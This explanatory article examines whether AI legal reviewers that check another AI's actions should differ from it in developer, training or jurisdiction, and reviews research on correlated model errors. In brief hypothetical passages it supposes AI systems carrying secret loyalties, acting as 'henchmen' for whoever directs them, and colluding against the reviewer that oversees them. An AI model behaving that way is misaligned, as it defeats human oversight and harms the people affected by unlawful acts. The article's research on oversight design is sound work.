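# Developer, training and jurisdictional diversity requirements for AI legal reviewers

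## What an AI legal reviewer does and who has proposed that it be independent

An AI legal reviewer is an AI model that judges whether another AI system's actions are lawful. The system under review, called the serving AI, works for an institution or an official, doing tasks such as drafting decisions, sending notices and moving money. A diversity requirement is a rule that the reviewer must differ from the serving AI in at least one of three ways: the company that developed it, its training, or the legal jurisdiction it comes from.

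Human institutions have similar rules. A company hires outside accountants to audit its books, and a judge steps aside from a case that involves a relative. It is harder to tell whether two AI systems are separate. Two products with different names may run on the same model, and rival companies may have trained their models on much the same text or on each other's outputs. A rule that only requires "another AI" could therefore allow a reviewer that differs very little from the system it reviews.

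AI legal review matters most for governments. Some are preparing to hand parts of official work to AI agents, which can act through a computer as well as write text. In the law review article *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that immunity rules already shield the state and its officials from many lawsuits. Unlike a human official, an AI agent also has no personal liability to deter it. The case for catching unlawful acts before they happen is therefore stronger for AI agents than for human staff.

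### One order, two models

Suppose a senior official at a national benefits agency instructs the agency's serving AI to stop housing payments to 4,000 people because a data match suggests that they do not live where they say they do. The serving AI drafts the order, prepares the letters and is ready to change the payment file. The governing statute allows the agency to stop a payment only after the recipient has had notice and fourteen days to reply. The draft order would stop the payments at once and send the letters the same day.

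The serving AI must submit the order to the legal reviewer before anything goes out. The reviewer receives the official's instruction, the draft, the facts behind it and access to the statute and case law, and it returns one of three verdicts. A pass lets the serving AI execute the order, a block stops the order, and an escalation holds it and sends it, with the reviewer's reasons, to a human lawyer. Escalation makes sense when the law is unclear or a fact is missing from the file. Here the reviewer should block the order because it skips the fourteen days. A reviewer can also check past orders for ones that a human should reverse, but by then some of the 4,000 may have missed their rent.

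The agency could send every order to a human lawyer instead. *Law-Following AI* rejects this as a routine practice for agents in general, because consulting a lawyer on every legal question would lose much of the efficiency that makes agents attractive. It predicts that specialist "AI lawyers" will advise agents at machine speed, with human lawyers handling some of the questions.

The serving AI could also be a law-following AI, designed to refuse illegal orders and to refuse illegal means to a lawful end. A good one would never have drafted this order. The reviewer is there in case the serving AI gets this wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods give no strong guarantee of law-following behaviour, and that an agent reasoning from the legal materials alone might reach radically unorthodox conclusions.

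The agency should most fear false agreement, in which the serving AI treats an unlawful order as lawful and the reviewer passes it. The file then looks better than it would have with no reviewer, because it carries two approvals, and the error may stay hidden until a tenant complains. Wrongly blocking a lawful order also does harm, since it delays the order and takes up a lawyer's morning, but somebody notices that mistake.

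### How developers make a model, and what "different" can mean

Models like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are trained in several stages. The developer first trains a network on an enormous body of text. The network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The result is the base model. Much of what the finished product can recall about the law, including repealed rules, comes from this stage.

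Later training turns the base model into something that an agency could use. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers gather judgments on the model's outputs from people and other AI models, then use them to bring the outputs closer to a written specification. Developers typically write their own specifications, which may address legality directly. *Law-Following AI* notes that OpenAI's has included a rule that its models comply with applicable laws. Two models built on the same base model but trained to different specifications can therefore differ considerably in what they refuse and still misread a statute in the same way.

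Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The new model learns the older model's answers and can also learn its mistakes, even if different companies own the two models. A model's lineage is the record of the earlier models, weights and outputs that went into it. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a base model or a training process. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so another company can download it, train it a little further and sell the result under a new name.

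A reviewer has a different developer from the serving AI when one organisation trained the serving AI and controls its weights, another trained the reviewer and controls its weights, and neither organisation owns or directs the other. If a legal-software firm sells the agency a reviewer that runs on the same model as the serving AI, the two have the same developer even though they come from different vendors.

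Two models' training can differ to varying degrees. The difference is small if they share a base model and differ only in later training. It is larger if they have separate base models with distillation between them, and larger still if they have separate bases, no common ancestor and separate specifications. Even then, their training data would overlap somewhat, because a country's statutes and judgments are the same for every developer. Legal texts also have faults. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, notes that briefs from even the largest law firms frequently contain errors, and that judicial opinions often omit part of the reasoning behind the result.

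Jurisdiction is the hardest of the three to define. Kolt and colleagues list the places that might determine which law an AI system should follow, including where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the affected people live. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users get to choose among these. For a reviewer, though, the law it applies is a separate matter from which state has power over its developer. Only the agency's own law can determine whether the benefits order is lawful, so a foreign reviewer would have to apply that law too. A foreign origin changes which state's authorities can compel the developer to alter the model. A "different jurisdiction" therefore has to mean that the developer, including its staff and servers, is under another state's authority.

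The differences can come apart, as some possible reviewers for the agency show.

| Reviewer | Different developer | Different training | Different jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the serving AI, with instructions to act as a lawyer | No | No | No |
| A model with a separate base, from the serving AI's developer | No | Partly | No |
| A domestic rival's adaptation of an open-weight model on which the serving AI also rests | Yes | Later training only | No |
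| A foreign company's model, distilled from the serving AI | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A foreign company's model with its own base and no distillation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How a review fails when both models look sound

The unlawful order can still get through even if both models have done well on their tests and explain their actions fluently.

Both models may make the same mistake without anyone intending it. Suppose the statute once let the agency suspend payments immediately on suspicion of a false address. Parliament repealed that rule a year ago, but thousands of web pages still set it out, and both models apply it. Each model's reasons then seem to confirm the other's. How well the reviewer protects against such mistakes depends on error correlation, the extent to which two models tend to be wrong on the same cases.

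The same people may instead control both models. Suppose most of the 4,000 live in districts that voted against the minister, and the data match is a pretext. If the minister's staff write the instructions for both systems, they can leave the fourteen-day check out of both. If one company made both models, someone senior there could use training to get the same result, for instance by giving both models a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. In either case, the order would pass however skilled the reviewer was in law.

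Finally, the two models may cooperate with each other against the review.

In principle, different training addresses the problem of the repealed statute. A different developer prevents one company from controlling both models, and a different jurisdiction prevents one state from controlling both developers. None of these requirements addresses the influence of the minister's staff, because they cover how the reviewer is made and not who operates it. The agency could meet all three by buying its reviewer from a foreign rival and still let the minister's office write the reviewer's instructions.

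### AI Guardians

The proposal closest in form to a legal reviewer is Etzioni and Etzioni's *Keeping AI Legal* (2016). It divides AI into operational programs, which do the work, and oversight programs, or "AI Guardians", which keep that work within the law. They argue that human inspectors need this help because operational programs keep learning after release, so a single test beforehand is not enough. These programs also make many decisions on their own, and people cannot follow the steps behind a decision.

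In one of the Etzionis' cases, a bank buys a loan program on the condition that it not use race or any proxy for race. The program turns down Black applicants whose credit scores match those of white applicants who got loans. A court then has to find out whether the programmers intended this or the program picked up a proxy from the data, and the Etzionis would give the court an "interrogator" program to do so. Another of their guardians, the "monitor", runs in a self-driving car and checks whether the car is learning from other drivers to break the speed limit. The benefits agency's reviewer is similar to the monitor because it checks each decision as it is made.

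In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), Etzioni and Etzioni are relaxed about who should build the guardians. The programmers of the software under review supply some of them, at the request of its owners and users, while courts and law enforcement employ others. The guardians' task in the paper is to verify that a system has not strayed too far from its programmers' guidelines. That standard suits a program that drifts but not one that does what its programmers wanted when what they wanted was unlawful, even though exposing such intent would be the interrogator's job in the bank case.

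The same article holds that a guardian need not be cleverer than the system it oversees, and compares it to a circuit breaker, which is much simpler than the wiring it protects. If this were true of legal review, a diversity requirement would be easier to meet, because the agency could accept a weaker reviewer to get one of separate origin. But the comparison fits checking a speed limit better than applying a statute. To see that the benefits order is unlawful, the reviewer has to find the current rule and apply it to the facts, which is roughly the task the serving AI got wrong.

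Independence hardly comes up, perhaps because Etzioni and Etzioni assume that guardians "have no motives or interests of their own", which they count as an advantage over human inspectors. They say this about privacy and intellectual property, but anyone who believed it in general would have little reason to ask who made a guardian. Their op-ed of the same year, *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI* (2016), calls for "a slew of AI guardians" to monitor, audit and interrogate other programs, verify that they comply and, in extreme cases, act as enforcers. It does not discuss where the guardians would come from.

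The Etzionis want the law to require guardians in one field, government surveillance, where guardians would audit the programs that collect and combine personal data. They later extended the idea to autonomous weapons. According to *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), a guardian would stop a weapon from targeting schools or from acting on information from a single source. This rule against relying on one source applies to the weapon's evidence, not to its overseer. The Etzionis admit that they have no new answer to the question of who guards the guardians, and they rely on an off switch controlled by humans.

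### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues instead put the restraint inside the agent. They contrast law-following AIs with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever directs them and treat the law only as a risk to manage. A henchman at the benefits agency would skip the fourteen days whenever it calculated that few recipients would sue. Their proposal mainly covers foundational law, such as constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law, and leaves agents some room to take legal risks. It is strictest about government, where an agency would have to show that an agent is law-following before deploying it, probably by having it reach a minimum score on a test.

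Several of their suggestions come close to an independent reviewer. Besides the "AI lawyers", they mention safety proposals in which trusted AI systems monitor untrusted ones, and they suggest that government agents might refuse to deal with agents that nobody has verified as law-following. They do not say where the lawyer or the monitor should come from. The monitor only has to be "trusted", and a developer will usually be inclined to trust its own model.

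The best support for a diversity requirement in *Law-Following AI* is a point about people. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks to go along, and some of them may refuse. The paper calls this reliance on a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant safeguard against tyranny, one that loyal AI agents would weaken. At the benefits agency, one serving AI replaces many clerks, any of whom might have questioned the order. A reviewer from the same model family would restore a step in the procedure but none of the variety. However, the paper's own remedy is to make the agents law-following, and it does not address variety among agents.

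They do worry about uniformity when it comes from the courts. If a single district judge could change the law for every law-following agent, that judge's mistakes and quirks would affect them all, so they tentatively suggest panels of judges picked at random from around the country. They also leave open whether an agent in the US executive branch may refuse to follow the President's interpretation of a statute. The benefits agency would face the same problem if government lawyers announced that the fourteen days no longer applied. A reviewer bound by that announcement would approve the order, whatever the reviewer's developer, training or home country.

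The Cambridge workshop considered whether an agent can judge the legality of its own next action, and how to measure how well it does so, since all of this depends on that ability. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report fast progress. GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points above GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal reasoning, and while GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams, the later model o3 earned several A+ grades. The researchers warn that evaluators should measure more than accuracy, including whether the system withstands adversarial inputs, whether readers can check its statements against a source, and whether people can understand its output. All of these would matter to the lawyer who receives an escalated order. The researchers add that many legal tests depend on the jurisdiction, so a high score on American law would be weak evidence about a reviewer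 that must apply another country's benefits statute.

The proceedings also list existing safeguards that help prevent governments from breaking the law, including injunctions, oaths, supervision and "multiple independent veto points". They place law-following AI in the same category. They do not propose giving a separately built model a veto, though this would be an easy extension.

### Several developers, against a coup

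The explicit call for different developers comes from work on a much more extreme danger than an unlawful benefits order. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could seize a state using AI more capable than top human experts. One of their candidate rules is that "Military AI systems should not be developed using a single provider". They explain that these systems should be designed and developed with AI from "multiple independent AI projects" to reduce secret loyalties.

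An appendix section headed "Balance of production" says there should be enough providers of autonomous military systems that sabotage by one would not suffice for a coup. It adds that this "alone isn't enough", because the providers might all use AI from one project, and that project could subvert everything they produce. The providers therefore need to use AI from several projects. The same reasoning applies well to legal review. The benefits agency would need a reviewer from a second developer, because a second vendor might use the same developer's AI as the first.

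In arguing against a single centralised AI project, Forethought observes that several projects of similar ability could "deploy AI systems that monitor each other in high-stakes settings", which would limit the harm from any one project's disloyal systems. The leading project's audit of its own models would be unreliable, partly because the auditing AI might have the same loyalty as the models it audited. Very nearly the same argument supports using a legal reviewer from another company. However, the argument requires the projects to be close in ability, a condition that the circuit-breaker comparison does not have.

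Elsewhere, the same work gives legal review to humans, suggesting that a court might have the chance to veto unlawful orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. It does not connect this veto to the rule about several projects. It also does not make different training a separate requirement. Independent projects will often have trained their models separately, but two projects that distilled their models from a common one could still meet the rule's wording. On jurisdiction, the work favours supporting frontier AI development in more than one country to spread decisions about AI between states, but it does not ask that a country check its AI with a foreign model.

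None of these proposals applies a diversity requirement to legal review itself, so anyone who wants one has to combine parts of several proposals. The idea of a second program comes from the Etzionis, the law as the standard and government as the setting come from O'Keefe and colleagues, and the separate developer comes from Forethought. Forethought wants several projects because insiders might sabotage systems that could decide a coup. That reason does not directly support the hope that a second developer's model would catch an honest misreading of a benefits statute. None of the proposals requires a reviewer to have different training or come from a different jurisdiction.

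## How often different models make the same mistake

A legal reviewer helps the benefits agency only when it stops an unlawful order that the serving AI has accepted. How often that happens depends on how many unlawful orders each model misses and how many of those both miss. Researchers have measured error rates and shared errors for many pairs of models, though mostly on tasks that have little to do with law.

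### The arithmetic of false agreement

Consider only the orders that really are unlawful. Let p₁ be the share of these that the serving AI takes to be lawful, and p₂ the share that the legal reviewer would pass if it saw all of them. The symbol ρ (rho) is the error correlation between the two models on these orders. The false-agreement rate, FA, is the share of unlawful orders that both models accept:

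FA = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives the formula for FA, the share of unlawful orders that both models accept, from the definition of correlation. Each model scores 1 on every unlawful order it accepts and 0 on every one it stops, so its average score is the share it accepts, p₁ for the first model and p₂ for the second. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both models accept the order, so the average product is FA and the covariance is FA − p₁p₂. A score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation ρ, and solving for FA gives FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes.

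If both models miss 10% of unlawful orders, the formula reduces to 1% + 9% × ρ. In this table, 0.26 is the correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models from different families, and 0.36 is the one they measured between models from the same family.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Unlawful orders that pass both models, if each misses 10% | Share of the serving AI's misses that the reviewer also passes | Unlawful orders that pass both models, if each misses 2% |
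|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% | 0.04% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 33% | 0.55% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42% | 0.75% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 2% |

The third column matters to anyone buying a reviewer. The serving AI should drop the orders it recognises as unlawful, so the unlawful orders that reach the reviewer are the ones the serving AI got wrong. A vendor could truthfully say that its reviewer catches 90% of unlawful orders, but with a correlation of 0.36, that reviewer would still pass 42 of every 100 unlawful orders that reach it.

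Reducing correlation also has a proportionally larger effect when models are more accurate. Cutting it from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about a fifth of the unlawful orders that both models miss when each misses 10%, and about a quarter when each misses 2%. Accuracy can still matter more than independence, since two related models that each miss 2% let fewer unlawful orders through than two unrelated models that each miss 10%.

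False agreement can never exceed the lower of the two miss rates, since both models have to miss the order. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. False agreement is 0.5% if their errors are unrelated, but it can reach 5% if the first model makes every mistake the second makes. Separate accuracy scores therefore leave a tenfold uncertainty about how often both models would miss the same order.

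### Pairing models from different families

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing the second model from another family reduces false agreement. They used 15 open-weight models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged fixed claims from five datasets covering plain facts, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension, whether one text follows from another, and the tone of film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

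For the main comparison, the researchers took each model's verdict from its internal activity rather than its written answer. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true claims from false ones in that activity. With mass-mean probes, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With logistic regression probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

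The formula explains most of this. The models were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims, and at that error rate chance overlap accounts for about half of all false agreement. Switching to a model from another family reduces that half only if the new model is more accurate, and in this experiment it was often less accurate. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they made more mistakes than the rest.

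Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this by keeping only the three families with several models. False agreement due to correlation then fell from 4.9% to 3.8% with mass-mean probes and from 4.6% to 4.3% with logistic probes, while false agreement due to chance rose a little with both. Overall, false agreement fell by about one percentage point with mass-mean probes and did not fall with logistic probes. The one-point drop was no longer statistically reliable when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

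False agreement between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The agency's choice of two models therefore matters far more than whether they belong to the same family. The researchers conclude that anyone choosing an overseer should measure accuracy and shared error directly, on material similar to the real task (part of this is possible even without an answer key). They also calculated that about 40% of the better probe's mistakes would be exposed by the other probe disagreeing, and the rest would go unflagged.

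### What a panel of reviewers is worth

If one extra reviewer catches less than expected, the agency might add several. A formula from survey sampling converts a panel of models into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ (phi) is the mean pairwise error correlation, or ρ averaged over every pair on the panel. Averaging k uncorrelated votes divides the variance by k. Correlation between the votes multiplies the resulting variance by 1 + (k − 1)φ, so the panel is only as informative as a smaller panel of uncorrelated voters. Nine models are equivalent to nine uncorrelated votes if φ is 0, but only one if φ is 1. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches but never exceeds 1/φ.

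*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges provided 1.96. With that correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A panel of two, which the agency would have with its serving AI and one reviewer, would provide 1.44.

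The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with near 0.02% if their errors had been independent. An agency should therefore be much less reassured when several reviewers unanimously approve an order than it would be if their errors were independent.

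Family membership explained little here too. Pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel fell to 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.456. This is awkward for legal review, where a human lawyer would like to see the reviewer's reasoning.

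Across three datasets, Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for ten human annotators, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because the majority human answer defines what is correct, so a mistake that most people make does not count as a mistake. Human panels may well be more varied than model panels, but the annotators were not lawyers.

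### Whether better models share fewer mistakes

More accurate models make fewer mistakes in total, but most of the evidence suggests that the mistakes they still make are more likely to be shared with other accurate models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers from more than 350 models. For pairs of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On a larger leaderboard run by Hugging Face, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

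How much a shared developer mattered depended on the leaderboard. On Helm, it was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, less than half of what a typical step up in one model's accuracy added. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer and a shared architecture were each associated with about 7 points more agreement, and accuracy mattered less. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

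This measure differs from ρ because it covers only cases where both models are wrong. The only way to be badly wrong about an unlawful order is to pass it, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often both models would do so. It is better evidence that they would pass it for the same mistaken reason.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied the trend more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 leaderboard models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Their measure subtracts the agreement that two models would reach just by being accurate. The remaining agreement, their overlap in mistakes, rose with capability. Harder questions explained only a little of the rise.

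Both studies cover older models. Goel and colleagues used models of the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 generation, and the newest models in Kim and colleagues' data date from 2024. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models by having GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. The three were right on 91% to 93% of 400 items. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Five small open-weight models were less accurate, at 66%, but their errors correlated at only 0.20.

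Among the leading models, choosing models from different companies again made no visible difference. Pairs of top models from different companies had a mean correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. With an 8% error rate and a correlation of 0.56, the false-agreement formula gives a rate of 4.8%, which means the second model would repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

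The 0.56 correlation may partly reflect errors in the answer key rather than shared misunderstanding. If the key is wrong on an item, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error, and this matters more when the models make few real errors. Hossain and colleagues drew their items from the second version of the RewardBench benchmark, which Kohli deliberately avoided because language models had supplied the reference answers for several of its categories. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed their estimate, but they tested this on the small models, which made so many real mistakes that a few bad labels had little effect. On another dataset, the three top models had a similar correlation, 0.60, though their accuracy there was only 71%.

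The highest figure comes from a forecasting study. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The 0.77 is not comparable with the other correlations because it mixes shared biases with uncertainty about the outcome. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0, and all three models face the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered "about 40%" to every question, with small random differences, would both be about 0.4 too high when the answer was no and about 0.6 too low when it was yes. Their errors would correlate almost perfectly, even if all they shared was not knowing the future. The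 models may well share real biases too, since all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

Software engineers faced the same question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the computer runs all the versions, and a voting routine takes the majority result. Engineers used two-version designs in aircraft controls and railway signalling. The predicted reliability rested on the assumption that independently developed programs would also fail independently.

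*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first direct test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random cases and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

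Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher could not explain them.

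Several of the shared faults were subtle mathematical errors. A program can test whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They do not think the specification was to blame.

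Advocates of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA and his former students, objected that the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had worked casually, that testing had been inadequate and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. The critics had counted identical faults in the code but had not tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are different. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since repeated the analysis on 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

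They also stressed that they had concluded only that failures were not independent for this problem, so calculations that assume independence may overstate reliability. They never said that extra versions were useless, and a table in the reply shows that adding versions helped. A single version failed on average in 0.0007 of cases, while a majority vote among three versions failed in 0.00004, about 17 times less often. Based on the failure counts in the original paper, a three-version vote would have failed in only about one case in a million if the versions had failed independently.

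In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models from several developers with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Programs from different agents often failed on the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

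Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 over all possible groups of three. Much of this drop came from outvoting one very poor program, which any two sound programs could do. That program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the original 387. Voting did almost nothing to correct the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases, presumably the ones that trigger it.

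### What carries over to legal review

The false-agreement formula applies to legal reviewers because it holds for any two models that give yes-or-no verdicts, but the correlations measured in these experiments do not carry over. Even excluding the forecasting result, they range from 0.20 among small models to 0.60 among leading ones, and they change with the task. Gorbett and colleagues' finding of 0.26 for factual claims and film reviews is therefore no reason to expect the same figure for benefits law. Measurements on legal questions are a better guide, but lawyers often disagree about the right answer, which complicates those measurements.

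The pattern of where errors coincide probably does carry over to legal review. Knight and Leveson's students made errors on the same easily overlooked special cases, and statutes are full of those. Two models from unrelated companies could both miss an exception in a later section or a rule that applies only to claims made before a certain date. A second opinion would therefore be least useful on orders that depend on such provisions, which are the ones where the agency would most want it.

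The agency's legal reviewer might repeat the serving AI's mistakes more often than these experiments suggest. The models in the studies judged the same material separately, whereas the reviewer reads a draft that the serving AI has written, perhaps with a confident account of why the order is lawful. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output, but they did not test this. However, the reviewer can look up the current statute, which none of the models in these tests could do. This would help with the repealed rule on immediate suspension, whoever developed the reviewer, provided that it reads the statute rather than relying on memory.

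The experiments also measured honest mistakes on questions that had not been chosen to fool the models. The average correlation would poorly predict how long the minister's staff would have to keep rewording an unlawful order before both models accepted it. It would not reveal a secret loyalty, which might never appear on an ordinary test.

On the other hand, Kohli's most discouraging result, that nine judges did hardly better than the best one, depends on majority voting, in which weaker judges can outvote a better one. The agency's reviewer has a veto instead. Adding it cannot increase the number of unlawful orders that get through, as long as the serving AI doesn't become less careful because a reviewer exists. It can increase the number of lawful orders that the agency delays.

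The gain from using a reviewer from a different model family looks small but real. Suppose there are 1,000 unlawful orders and each model misses 10% of them. Without a reviewer, 100 get through. A reviewer from the same family lets 42 through if the correlation between the models' misses is 0.36, while one from another family lets 33 through if the correlation is 0.26. Most of the benefit comes from having a reviewer at all. Stopping those nine additional orders is still worthwhile if each could cut off the rent of thousands of people and the only extra cost is a contract with another supplier. But the advantage disappears if the reviewer from another family is noticeably less accurate. If it missed 15% of unlawful orders, about 43 would get through.

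A rule against using a second copy of the serving AI as the reviewer may achieve more than a rule requiring a model from a different family. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how closely errors matched on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. Errors correlated at 0.91 between repeated answers from the same small model and at 0.59 between different small models. Models from the same family did not have measurably more similar errors than models from different families. If yes-or-no legal verdicts behaved similarly, and each model missed 10% of unlawful orders, 92 of the 1,000 unlawful orders would get past both the serving AI and a second copy, compared with 63 if the reviewer were a different model.

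The coding experiment suggests that a different model would be good at catching an odd misreading that only the serving AI makes, but poor at catching one that nearly every model has learned. The agency has to choose its serving AI before it knows which kind of mistake it will face, and a model that passes every acceptance test can still be the one that fails 10,469 times.

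## Whether models agree on legal questions, and whether agreement means they are right

The order in the benefits case skips a notice period that the statute plainly requires, so a reviewer that approves it has made a mistake. Suppose instead that the agency waited the fourteen days but sent the notice only to an online account that many of the 4,000 recipients have never opened. Competent lawyers could argue either way about whether that counts as notice. Until a court rules, nobody can be certain which answer is right, so the question can't be used to measure reviewers' error rates or error correlations.

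### What counts as a legal error

Researchers have checked models' answers to legal questions against court rulings, the opinions of panels of lawyers, and the answers to cases so clear that nobody should dispute them.

A court ruling has authority, but in a close case it is a poor test of whether a model's answer is right. If the judges split two to one, one majority judge voting differently would have reversed the ruling. Models may also remember the ruling. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models the facts and central question of 110 divided US Supreme Court cases. The models' answers matched the majority's in 91% of cases on average, and in 97% for Claude Opus 5. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to recall. Two models that each match 95% of the rulings must agree with each other in at least 90% of cases, but they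 may agree only because both remember the same published judgments.

Lawyers can give an opinion before any court rules, but they disagree too. In the same study, three law-trained annotators labelled the legal philosophy behind each judicial opinion, and any two of them chose the same label 69% of the time. Their kappa, a score that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.47. Labelling a judge's philosophy is probably more subjective than judging legality, so lawyers might agree more about whether a benefits order is lawful.

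Reviewers can also agree often just because nearly every case has the same answer. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators working on European Court of Human Rights cases agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14 because the step was nearly always present. Similarly, if 99% of the benefits agency's orders are lawful, two models that approve every order will always agree and will be right 99% of the time, but they will never stop an unlawful order.

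Leading models do very well on plain cases, which avoid most of these difficulties. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used AI models to repeat an experiment in which 61 US federal judges decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a car accident. Some versions required the law of the state where the accident happened, and others required the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the designated answer every time, while the judges chose it 52% of the time. Posner and Saran caution that some judges may have been using the discretion allowed by the looser test, so the designated answer is debatable even here.

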